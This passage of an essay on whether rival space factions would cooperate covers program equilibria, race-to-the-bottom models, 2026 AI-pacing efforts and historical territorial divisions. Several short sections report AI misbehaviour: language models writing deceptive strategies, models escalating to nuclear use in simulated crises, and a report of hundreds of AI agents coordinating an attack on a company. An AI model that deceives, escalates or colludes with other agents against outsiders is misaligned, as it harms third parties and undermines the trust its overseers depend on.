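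Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain almost any bargain, including unfair ones, as long as each player gets at least its threat point, the most it can secure when everyone else tries to keep its payoff down (1 in this game). Programs could lock in the lopsided split from the repeated game (4 for A and 1.5 for B) in a single round, even if the players care nothing about the future. Like the folk theorem, though, the result doesn't show which bargain rivals would choose.

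### Cooperation by proof

Peace that depends on the programs having identical code is fragile. If one faction adds a comment to its code, the programs no longer match and both grab, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. They propose a program called FairBot, which holds back if it can prove the other program will hold back against it, and otherwise grabs.

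Two FairBots seem to face a circular problem, since each waits for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves it. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement P would make P true, it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots hold back". If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and hold back, which would make P true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so it can also prove P. Both programs then find the proof and hold back. This works even if the two factions wrote their programs in different languages.

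FairBot also holds back against a program that never grabs, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which holds back only if it can also prove that the other program would grab against a program that always grabs. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but grabs against programs that always hold back. The peaceable settlers that Sagan and Newman expected would do badly against PrudentBot if their restraint didn't depend on how others behaved.

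People can easily misjudge what such programs will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two programs. The trusting one holds back unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its rival will grab. The suspicious one grabs unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its rival will hold back. If the length limit is high enough, two trusting programs both grab, while two suspicious ones both hold back.

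Löb's theorem explains both results. Two trusting programs would grab if they found a proof that both will grab. The theorem implies that such a proof exists, and the programs find it, so both grab. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two suspicious programs would do, around 95% wrongly expected them to grab.

The programs must also be allowed to consider long enough proofs. A trusting program limited to proofs of 10 characters holds back even against a program that always grabs, because no proof that the other program will grab is that short. A billion characters, about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. Searching blindly through proofs of that length would take impossibly long, but the designers could put the right proof first in the search. Factions could therefore do most of the work of finding the proof before departure and send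 it with the probes.

The result also holds with some randomness. If each suspicious program requires only a 90% chance that its rival will hold back, and then holds back 90% of the time itself, both hold back together at least 80% of the time.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between human institutions, where two that get along only because neither understands the other might start to fight once each sees how the other works. They suggest that institutions adopt the suspicious rule before revealing their inner workings. This complicates the usual case for inspections in space, since more openness could worsen relations between rivals who had been giving each other the benefit of the doubt.

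A program can also run its rival's code instead of proving things about it. If each program simply runs the other, the process never ends. It does end if each program holds back without checking in 1% of cases and otherwise does whatever the rival's program does when run. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 100 nested runs on average, and a program that always grabs gets only 1.04 on average against one of them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider programs of this kind relatively robust because they respond in the same way to rivals that behave the same.

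### Which program is really running?

All these results assume that the code a faction shows is the code it runs. Tennenholtz has one computer run both programs, and Critch and colleagues assume that each side can see everything. Rivals in the solar system could perhaps come close to meeting this assumption by inspecting every probe together and loading the same software onto all of them.

Settlements around different stars have no shared computer. One settlement can send another a copy of its program by radio, but the file doesn't prove what the sender's machines are running, and the sender could replace the program the next day. Even with honest access to the code, the receiver might miss hidden behavior, as a 2015 contest to write software that secretly accepted fake warheads suggests.

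Present AI systems make the problem harder. A language model consists mostly of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove much about what it will do. The suspicious program grabs from any rival it can't analyse, even a peaceful one. Advanced AIs might avoid this problem by leaving particular decisions to much simpler programs that both sides can understand, but they would still have to show that those programs were actually making the decisions.

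### Threats in code

The same techniques make threats credible. Suppose A and B want to divide 100 stars, and A publishes a program that claims 90 and burns all 100 unless B's program accepts the other 10. B does better with 10 than with none, so it submits a program that accepts. If B had published first, it could have taken the 90. If both publish such programs at the same time, all the stars burn. So software that could replace a ruler in enforcing agreements also gives each faction a reason to commit before its rivals do.

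Tennenholtz's limit still applies, because no equilibrium can leave a faction with less than its threat point. But that point may be very low. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals, and the worst she can do to Bob is carry out the threat on a huge scale. Any demand that leaves Bob slightly better off than if she did so can be part of an equilibrium.

Bob could send a program that never gives in to threats. If Alice reads it before she commits herself, she gains nothing by threatening him, but if she has already committed herself, the animals suffer anyway.

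### Language models in the same games

Researchers have tested current AI systems in many of these games. Early results with shared resources were poor. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), groups of language models managed fisheries and pastures, and even the best of 15 models sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.

More recent experiments have found large differences between models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against classic strategies such as Tit for Tat. Players that scored well became more numerous in the next phase. The chance that a match would end after each round varied between tournaments and was as high as 75% in some. At 75%, the discount factor is 0.25, which is too low for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation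 at the usual payoffs.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to cooperate again after an opponent had exploited it. In many of the nearly 32,000 explanations they wrote for their moves, the models discussed how long the game might last and what the opponent was likely to do.

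Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of models contribute to a shared fund, with the option of joining an institution that could punish free riders. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high. The low contributions are consistent with the one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which players who work out their own best move defect.

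Simulated international crises have gone worse. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, as game theorists would expect in any game with a known last round.

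Language models have also played Tennenholtz's game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had them write programs that could read each other's code. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

These experiments are weak evidence about how AIs would behave over centuries. The models were trained on text about Axelrod's tournaments and the Cold War, so they may be imitating what people write about such games. They lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. A change in the wording or a deadline can alter the outcome, and companies replace their models within months. Most seriously, the experiments used general-purpose assistants, whereas a faction would train its AI to serve the faction. Such an AI might cooperate or not depending on what its makers wanted, and a peaceful faction's AI could copy many of a ruthless one's methods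 through strategy stealing.

AIs can cooperate with each other without benefiting anyone else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated in an attack on an outside company.

### Racing to the Precipice

Rival factions have to build their AIs before the AIs can negotiate for them, and the factions may rush the work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skipping safety precautions. The paper is about AI, but its model fits any technology with a large reward for finishing first. It could also describe factions that launch self-replicating probes before checking that the probes will obey them.

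Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

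The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

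se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because ability then matters more relative to recklessness. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the greatest possible gap in ability counts for twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
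|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's ability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team and e is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

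Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. When ability matters less (μ = 1) and enmity is 0.5, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster if each knows only its own ability, and a 42% chance if each also knows the other's.

More rivals can make the race safer. If ability matters a great deal (μ = 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak. But Armstrong and colleagues think that merging teams would usually help more than dividing them, and that building trust or sharing discoveries could reduce enmity.

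The model leaves out bargaining and assumes a single winner takes a decisive lead. It also treats all teams as equally hostile and has them choose their safety level once. If the teams could agree on a higher level and check that everyone kept to it, they could avoid much of the danger. AI companies and governments tried to start doing this in 2026.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes a similar problem. Companies and countries may need time to deal with the risks of automated AI research, but each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the technology. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination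 may be necessary. Such common knowledge would help a lot if the companies are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and according to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment. This was probably the easiest of the three proposals to adopt, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

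Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may damage its reputation but faces no legal penalty.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate shows how much speed Anthropic would have to give up under Amodei's proposal. It doesn't show that the proposal failed, since METR had begun its work before he made it and finished in late October.

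Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues had noted the same dilemma, that secrecy can make a race safer but also makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

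### Washington and Beijing

Governments have had even more trouble than companies. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the Chinese side soon turned the conversation to US export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, later said Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit any capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries did make a narrow agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, where each side had good reason to fear the other's mistakes.

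In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was unclear whether a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent or a market crash would count as an incident, or who would answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree when to tell each other.

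Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and the United States had tightened its chip controls only days before, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for coordination on safety, but Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

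None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may go. They mostly help rivals see what the others are doing, or warn each other when something goes wrong. These are useful first steps towards agreeing on a limit, but in the race model, information can also increase the danger if no such agreement follows.

Amodei returned to the subject in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discussed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei now wants American law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. He also wants the law to pace the most advanced development and set a speed limit that would prevent fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Mowshowitz supports much of this, but objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence to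 set a good example, and that this encourages others to race.

A speed limit in one country would leave its foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei responds that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. His argument holds in the race model if the lead is large and both sides know it. But Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, the lead may provide much less safety than Amodei expects, and efforts to hold China back could increase the enmity that makes a small lead dangerous.

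## What happened when rivals expanded into new territory on Earth?

In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide an ocean and whatever lay beyond it, before either knew what was there. Columbus had returned from the Caribbean the year before, and both crowns wanted the lands he had found. The Treaty of Tordesillas set a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues (about 2,000 km) west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain could claim new lands to the west of it and Portugal new lands to the east. Two factions could divide the sky in a similar way, using the plane of the galaxy as the boundary.

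No higher authority could enforce the line between Spain and Portugal. The pope approved it in 1506, but he had no fleet. Nobody could check it properly either, because sailors couldn't yet measure longitude and the joint expedition that was supposed to mark the line never sailed. When Spanish ships reached the Moluccas, the spice islands of today's Indonesia, by sailing west, both crowns claimed them. Spain sold its claim to Portugal in 1529 for 350,000 ducats, although the islands later turned out to be in Portugal's half anyway. Spain then colonised the Philippines, which were also in Portugal's half, and Portuguese settlers spread far to the west of the line in Brazil. The two crowns finally abandoned the line in 1750. It had lasted that long despite many violations, probably because each side had plenty to do in its own half.

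France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the division made at Tordesillas. The French king is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left him out. The people who already lived in the Americas had no say, and most of them died over the following century or so, mainly from diseases that the Europeans brought. The treaty was a success for cooperation only between Spain and Portugal, which avoided a war with each other and were left free to conquer other peoples.

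### Africa without a war between Europeans

The partition of Africa followed the same pattern on a larger scale. European powers controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on rules for claiming new stretches of coast. Pairs of European governments settled most of Africa's borders in later treaties, not at the conference. The conference may even have encouraged governments to hurry, because it required a power to occupy a coast before others had to recognise its claim.

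From 1815 to 1914, European rivals hurried to claim new territory but did not fight each other over it. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that no European state conquered territory from another's established colonies in that period. Four of the 29 wars between European powers in the previous century were contests over colonies, according to the count he uses, but none of the 18 wars from 1815 to 1914 was.

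Britain and France came closest to war in 1898 at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. A small French expedition arrived first and claimed it by occupation. Britain claimed it by right of conquest from the Sudanese state it had just defeated. Both governments published long legal arguments to show that they had not violated the other's territory, which would have been pointless if each had thought it could take whatever it wanted. But Britain also had far more soldiers nearby and refused to negotiate until the French left, which they did. A weaker side that feared losing would have behaved in much the same way, so Fashoda is weak evidence for the power of law, and the century without a single conquest is better evidence.

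Goettlich attributes the peace to a double standard. Europeans treated each other's borders as binding because they regarded each other as civilised, and they denied that status to the people whose land they were taking. They also kept the peace because colonists were few and feared revolts, so a war between Europeans could have led all of them to lose their colonies. When the First World War began, a newspaper in British Kenya argued for neutrality so that British and German settlers could both "continue to carry the white man's burden". Settlers on both sides in East Africa tried to stay out of the war, but London overruled them.

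This restraint applied only among members of the European system. European powers repeatedly took land from the Ottoman Empire, which they did not accept as civilised, and the United States, which was outside the system, took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. Africans suffered most of the harm. In the Congo, which the Belgian king Leopold II ruled as his private property with the other powers' approval, forced labour, famine and disease probably killed millions.

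### Gold claims and land rushes

The gold miners who reached California from 1848 had to divide the land among themselves. The United States had just taken the territory from Mexico and had no law for private mining claims there, and its few soldiers were deserting to look for gold. Miners in each district held a meeting, fixed the size of a claim, and required each owner to keep working it. If anyone seized another miner's claim, the others were supposed to throw him out.

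The economist John Umbeck argued that these rules rested on the threat of force. A miner would accept a share only if it was worth at least as much as what he expected to win by fighting, which is also the condition for peace in Fearon's model of war. Nearly every miner had a gun, and armed men were about equally dangerous, so the shares had to be roughly equal. On this account, the miners were peaceful because they were evenly armed, so the argument is much less reassuring for a weak settler with a strong neighbour.

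The even division also covered only some of the people there. California imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners in 1850, many districts kept out Chinese and Mexican miners, and Native people had no vote at the miners' meetings. The Native population of California fell from about 150,000 to about 30,000 between the late 1840s and 1870, through disease, hunger and killing.

Requiring people to work a claim in order to keep it also limited how much any one person could take. Farmland was different, because a settler could occupy it years before it was worth farming. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) examines how a race to claim land can use up the land's value. Suppose a farm will be worth $1,000 on the day a railway arrives, but anyone who farms it earlier loses $100 a year. The best plan is to wait for the railway. But if the land belongs to whoever settles it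 first, someone will come a year early to gain $900, someone else two years early to gain $800, and so on, until the winner arrives ten years early and gains nothing.

If one settler is better at living without a railway and loses only $60 a year, he still has to arrive just before his rivals would, so he loses about $600 in total and keeps about $400. The waste is therefore greatest when the settlers are evenly matched. A government could have avoided it by auctioning the land, since the buyer would pay for the farm and then wait for the railway.

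The rivals in space that Sandberg describes had a reason to wait, because a better ship could overtake one that left earlier. Prairie settlers lacked that reason, since a later wagon could not overtake a family already living on the land. Whether a race for the stars would start too early therefore depends largely on how fast ships are still improving.

Governments sometimes tried to make the start fair. In Oklahoma, the US government bought out the claims of the Creek and Seminole peoples, whom it had earlier moved to the region by force or threat, and offered two million acres to settlers in plots of 160 acres. At noon on 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people raced in to claim about 12,500 plots, or one for every four people. The government had soldiers, courts and a map, but it could not make everyone wait for the start. Some settlers had slipped past the soldiers and hidden inside, and they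 took many of the best plots before the others arrived.

### Antarctica and the deep seabed

Antarctica is the closest thing on Earth to an empty planet. Seven countries had claimed parts of it by the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired machine guns over the heads of a British party to drive it away. The treaty that twelve countries signed in 1959 lets countries keep their claims, but nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen one, which removes the main reason to race. The treaty also bans military bases and lets the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time.

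The Antarctic Treaty has lasted for more than 60 years without a police force. It displaced no one, though countries outside the original group complained in the 1980s that a few countries were running a whole continent. The treaty has been tested less than the others, because nobody has yet found a way to make much money from Antarctica's minerals. When mining began to look possible, the parties negotiated rules for it, dropped them after France and Australia objected, and in 1991 agreed to ban it. From 2048, any of the main parties can ask for a review of the ban.

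The seabed far from any coast shows what can happen when a shared territory starts to look profitable. In 1982 a United Nations convention made the minerals there the common heritage of humankind. In 1984, before the convention took effect, eight industrial countries made their own arrangement for dividing the seabed, agreeing not to license overlapping claims. The convention took effect in 1994 and created the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on about 54% of the ocean floor. The United States never joined. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the Authority still hasn't finished its mining rules.

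In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including those for international waters. A new rule in January 2026 let companies apply to explore and to mine in a single step. The day after it came out, a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of that area overlap with areas for which the company's other subsidiaries hold contracts from the Seabed Authority, so the company is in effect using both the American and the international permit systems.

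The zone covers about 4.5 million square kilometres and contains an estimated 21 billion tonnes of metal-rich nodules, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The application covers about 1.4% of that area, which would hold roughly 300 million tonnes if the nodules are evenly spread. Three other companies have applied to explore in the zone under American law.

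Courts may still slow this down. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued in September over documents the American regulator had not published. In November the company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The convention had held off commercial mining for three decades, although for most of that time nobody was ready to mine. If American permits lead to mining, the losers will be the countries that were promised a share of the common heritage and have no ships of their own.

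This case is the least encouraging for an agreement about asteroids or stars. One powerful country got around the Seabed Authority without attacking it. It stayed out, waited until the minerals became valuable, and wrote its own rules.

### How often do states still take land?

Conquest became less successful after 1945, but it didn't stop. The political scientist Mark Zacher counted territorial wars between states from 1648 to 2000. The first three columns below come from his list, as Goettlich reproduces it, and the last two are calculated from those three.

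| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that moved territory | Share | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

The share of conflicts in which territory changed hands fell from about 80% to 30%. But there were so many more conflicts after 1945 that the number in which territory changed hands was slightly higher per decade than in the nineteenth century. The number of states also grew, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 189 in 2000, so the danger to any one state fell a great deal.

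Researchers often credit a norm against conquest for its decline since 1945. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data and found that the norm had less effect than they had thought. States now rarely try to conquer a whole country, but attempts to take part of one stayed far more common than earlier studies recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large territories. Now they more often seize a small area and hope to avoid a war, preferring places with few people and no garrison.

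Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the value of the land explains little about which disputes escalate. They argue that people often seize territory so that others will see them do it, partly to advance their military careers.

Nearly everywhere in the solar system has few people and no garrison. If the pattern carried over, the likely danger would be the seizure of a small mining site before anyone could respond, more than the conquest of a settled planet. Larger conquests still happen, however. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and declared four more Ukrainian regions annexed in 2022, and at the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine. Goettlich thinks such wars are more likely to change how states apply the rule against conquest than to abolish it, just as the nineteenth-century rule protected only some borders.

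### War and the growth of states

Most of these records describe rivals who already had large states behind them. Rivalry may also be why those states became so large. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, using a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

They divided the land into squares 100 km wide. Each square with farming begins as an independent society, and each can acquire traits that help millions of people work together, such as a professional bureaucracy or trust between strangers. These traits burden the people who have them, so a society loses them much more easily than it gains them, and without war they would stay rare.

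Neighbours attack each other at random. A society's strength is

P = 1 + βUS

where S is its number of squares, U is the average number of cooperative traits per square, and β sets how much the traits matter. Defenders also get a bonus for mountains. An attack succeeds with probability

(P of attacker − P of defender) / (P of attacker + P of defender)

and always fails if the attacker is weaker. Suppose β is 1 and two societies on flat land have ten squares each. If the attacker averages four traits and the defender two, their strengths are 41 and 21, and the attack has about a 32% chance of taking a square. The winner may then impose its traits on the people there, or kill or expel them. This becomes more likely as military technology improves, and in the simulation that technology spreads outwards from the grasslands of central Asia, where horse-riding nomads historically developed much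 of it.

Turchin and colleagues compared their model's results with historical maps of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when such states existed, across 7,941 data points. That fell to 16% when they removed the effect of military technology, and to 17% when the technology started in random places instead of beside the grasslands. Mountains mattered less, since the model still accounted for 48% without them.

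That is a good fit for a simple model, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about cooperation. The maps record the size of states, not trust or bureaucracy. The social scientist Russell Thomas objected that the "ultrasocial traits" could be any resource that makes a region powerful. Turchin and his co-authors replied that their traits are a disadvantage to the people who have them, and that the puzzle is why such traits spread at all. The traits in the model do work that way, but this doesn't show that they are the ones that built the empires.

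Thomas (2013) also questioned whether the horse technology explains the pattern, and suspected that the simulation's starting conditions had predetermined the result. Turchin correctly pointed out that Egypt, Mesopotamia and north China start like everywhere else. But the simulation does assume that the military technology starts beside the grasslands, and its fit depends heavily on that assumption.

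Madge, Colavizza and colleagues later re-ran the model in *Assessing simulations of imperial dynamics and conflict in the ancient world* (2019). They found good agreement with population density and some agreement with the record of wars in Europe, but the model did not reproduce the shapes of individual states. The fit also got significantly worse when societies preferred to attack weaker neighbours, as a sensible conqueror would. This suggests that the model describes the broad effect of centuries of war better than how any ruler decided to fight.

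Turchin later worked on a test of 17 theories of how societies became complex. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the results again favoured military technology, this time together with productive agriculture. *Spread of the cycles* calls the process a "competitive ratchet", in which better harvests fed bigger armies and bigger states displaced smaller ones. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, societies have also shrunk and become simpler many times, though less often than they have grown.

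### Does cooperation keep growing in scale?

Some writers extend this pattern from empires to all of life. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that selection drives the trend Tomasik found towards larger cooperating units. He expects the next steps to be a united planet and then groups of planets, up to whole galaxies.

Stewart uses what he calls management to answer the usual objection that selfish members of a group do better than generous ones, so groups should break down from within. Management is anything in the group that can reward members who contribute and suppress those who don't. A government punishes thieves, and a company pays people who work and fires people who don't. When helping the group benefits them, selfish members will help it too, and well-managed groups outcompete the others.

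The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought trends like this could be an illusion. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even random change would make the most complex organism more complex over time. Bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years and are thriving. Stewart replies that his trend has a known cause, and that many bacteria stay separate only because no form of management can reach them. Some live in gaps between soil grains, where a larger body held together by physical contact wouldn't fit.

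This reply weakens Stewart's own forecast. If bacteria remain separate wherever management can't reach, settlements around distant stars should too, because warnings and penalties would take too long to arrive. Stewart allows for physical limits in general but doesn't discuss this one.

He also accepts the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that nobody extend a trend into the future unless its cause will keep operating. By his own account, this cause stops operating at the scale of a planet, because groups became better at cooperating by competing with other groups, and Earth can have only one global organisation at a time. He concludes that people will have to unite the planet deliberately, and warns that they may fail. If the theory is consistent with both unity and collapse, neither outcome would test it.

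The word "cooperation" also makes much of this growth sound more voluntary than it was, since Stewart's idea of management includes submission to a ruler. In Turchin's simulation, cooperative traits spread when a conqueror imposes them or removes the people who lack them. People inside a large empire may cooperate well, but many of their ancestors became part of it because they lost a war. Tomasik expects powerful actors to keep helping each other because it benefits them, but he is much less sure that anyone will keep caring about the powerless. The history of expansion on Earth supports his doubt.

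### How far does the comparison reach?

Distance changes most of the mechanisms behind these cases. Britain and France could threaten each other at Fashoda because each could telegraph orders and send ships within weeks, and because a war would have ruined their other business around the world. Neighbours in the solar system would be in a similar position. Settlements around different stars would have little to trade except information and no quick way to punish anyone, so several of the reasons Europeans stayed at peace would not apply to them.

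Space settlers would also lack the Europeans' least creditable reason to cooperate. Colonists in Africa stood together partly because they feared the people they ruled. If space is uninhabited, settlers will have no such people to fear or dispossess. That would remove the worst harm of expansion on Earth, unless the settlers meet aliens or later decide that some of the minds they have created don't matter morally.

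Several other differences should make space more peaceful. Conquerors on Earth gained people to tax and put to work, whereas settlers with self-replicating machines can make their own workers. According to Goettlich, nationalism contributed to nearly every war in nineteenth-century Europe, often because one nation's people lived on both sides of a border. Light years of empty space would keep populations from overlapping. And while unclaimed stars remain, settlers have little reason to take one that already has an owner.

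Distance also weakens the process that built large states. In Turchin's simulation, each border square can attack every year, so 3,000 years of history contains 3,000 rounds. Between stars 20 light years apart, a fleet at half the speed of light would take 40 years to arrive, so the same period has time for only 75 rounds. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early unity to a single fertile core, and Europe's many rival states partly to the mountains and seas between its good farmland. By that reasoning, the gaps between stars should produce many separate powers, as the competitive premise requires, but without the constant fighting that made the surviving states alike.

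Governments that expanded into distant territory could not always control their agents there. In 1885 Russian troops attacked an Afghan force near Panjdeh, which brought Russia and Britain close to war. Goettlich thinks the officers there probably acted without orders. In 1876 Russia's foreign minister learned of the annexation of Kokand only after his government had decided on it. The British commissioner who helped mark the Afghan border argued that with a clear line, peace would no longer be "at the mercy of any ambitious frontier officer". An interstellar settlement would have to be run entirely by distant officers like these, or by machines acting on old instructions.

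These cases don't show that rivals usually agree, even though all of them include a treaty or a set of local rules. Tordesillas, Berlin and the Antarctic Treaty are famous because they produced a document, and frontiers where nobody agreed on anything are less likely to have a name. The list would be much less peaceful if the Berlin Conference were replaced with the Ohio Valley, where French and British colonists started fighting in 1754 and set off the Seven Years' War.

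Even five cases drawn at random would prove little. If rivals agreed only 55% of the time, all five cases would still end in agreement about one time in 20. The cases also aren't independent, because many of the same powers appear in several of them and knew how earlier divisions had turned out. It's also unclear what to count as a case, and the choice changes the rate. The partition of Africa could be one agreement between Europeans, dozens of border treaties, or hundreds of wars against Africans.

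## Has rivalry or cooperation driven spaceflight so far?

Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union explains most of the hurry of spaceflight in the 1960s, but cooperation shaped its rules. In 1967, in the middle of the race to the Moon, the two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, under which neither can own the Moon. The treaty is still in force.

### The money behind Apollo

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in April 1961. Six weeks later President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for landing an American on the Moon within the decade. According to Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*, the Apollo programme took more than 4% of the federal budget in 1965 and employed over 400,000 people, directly or indirectly. (The 4% is really the share for the whole of NASA, the US space agency, though Apollo was by far its largest project.)

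| Year | NASA spending, in dollars of the time | Share of federal spending | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.8% | Kennedy sets the goal |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% | Spending peaks |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% | First landing |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% | Last landing |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% | Joint flight with the Soviet Union |

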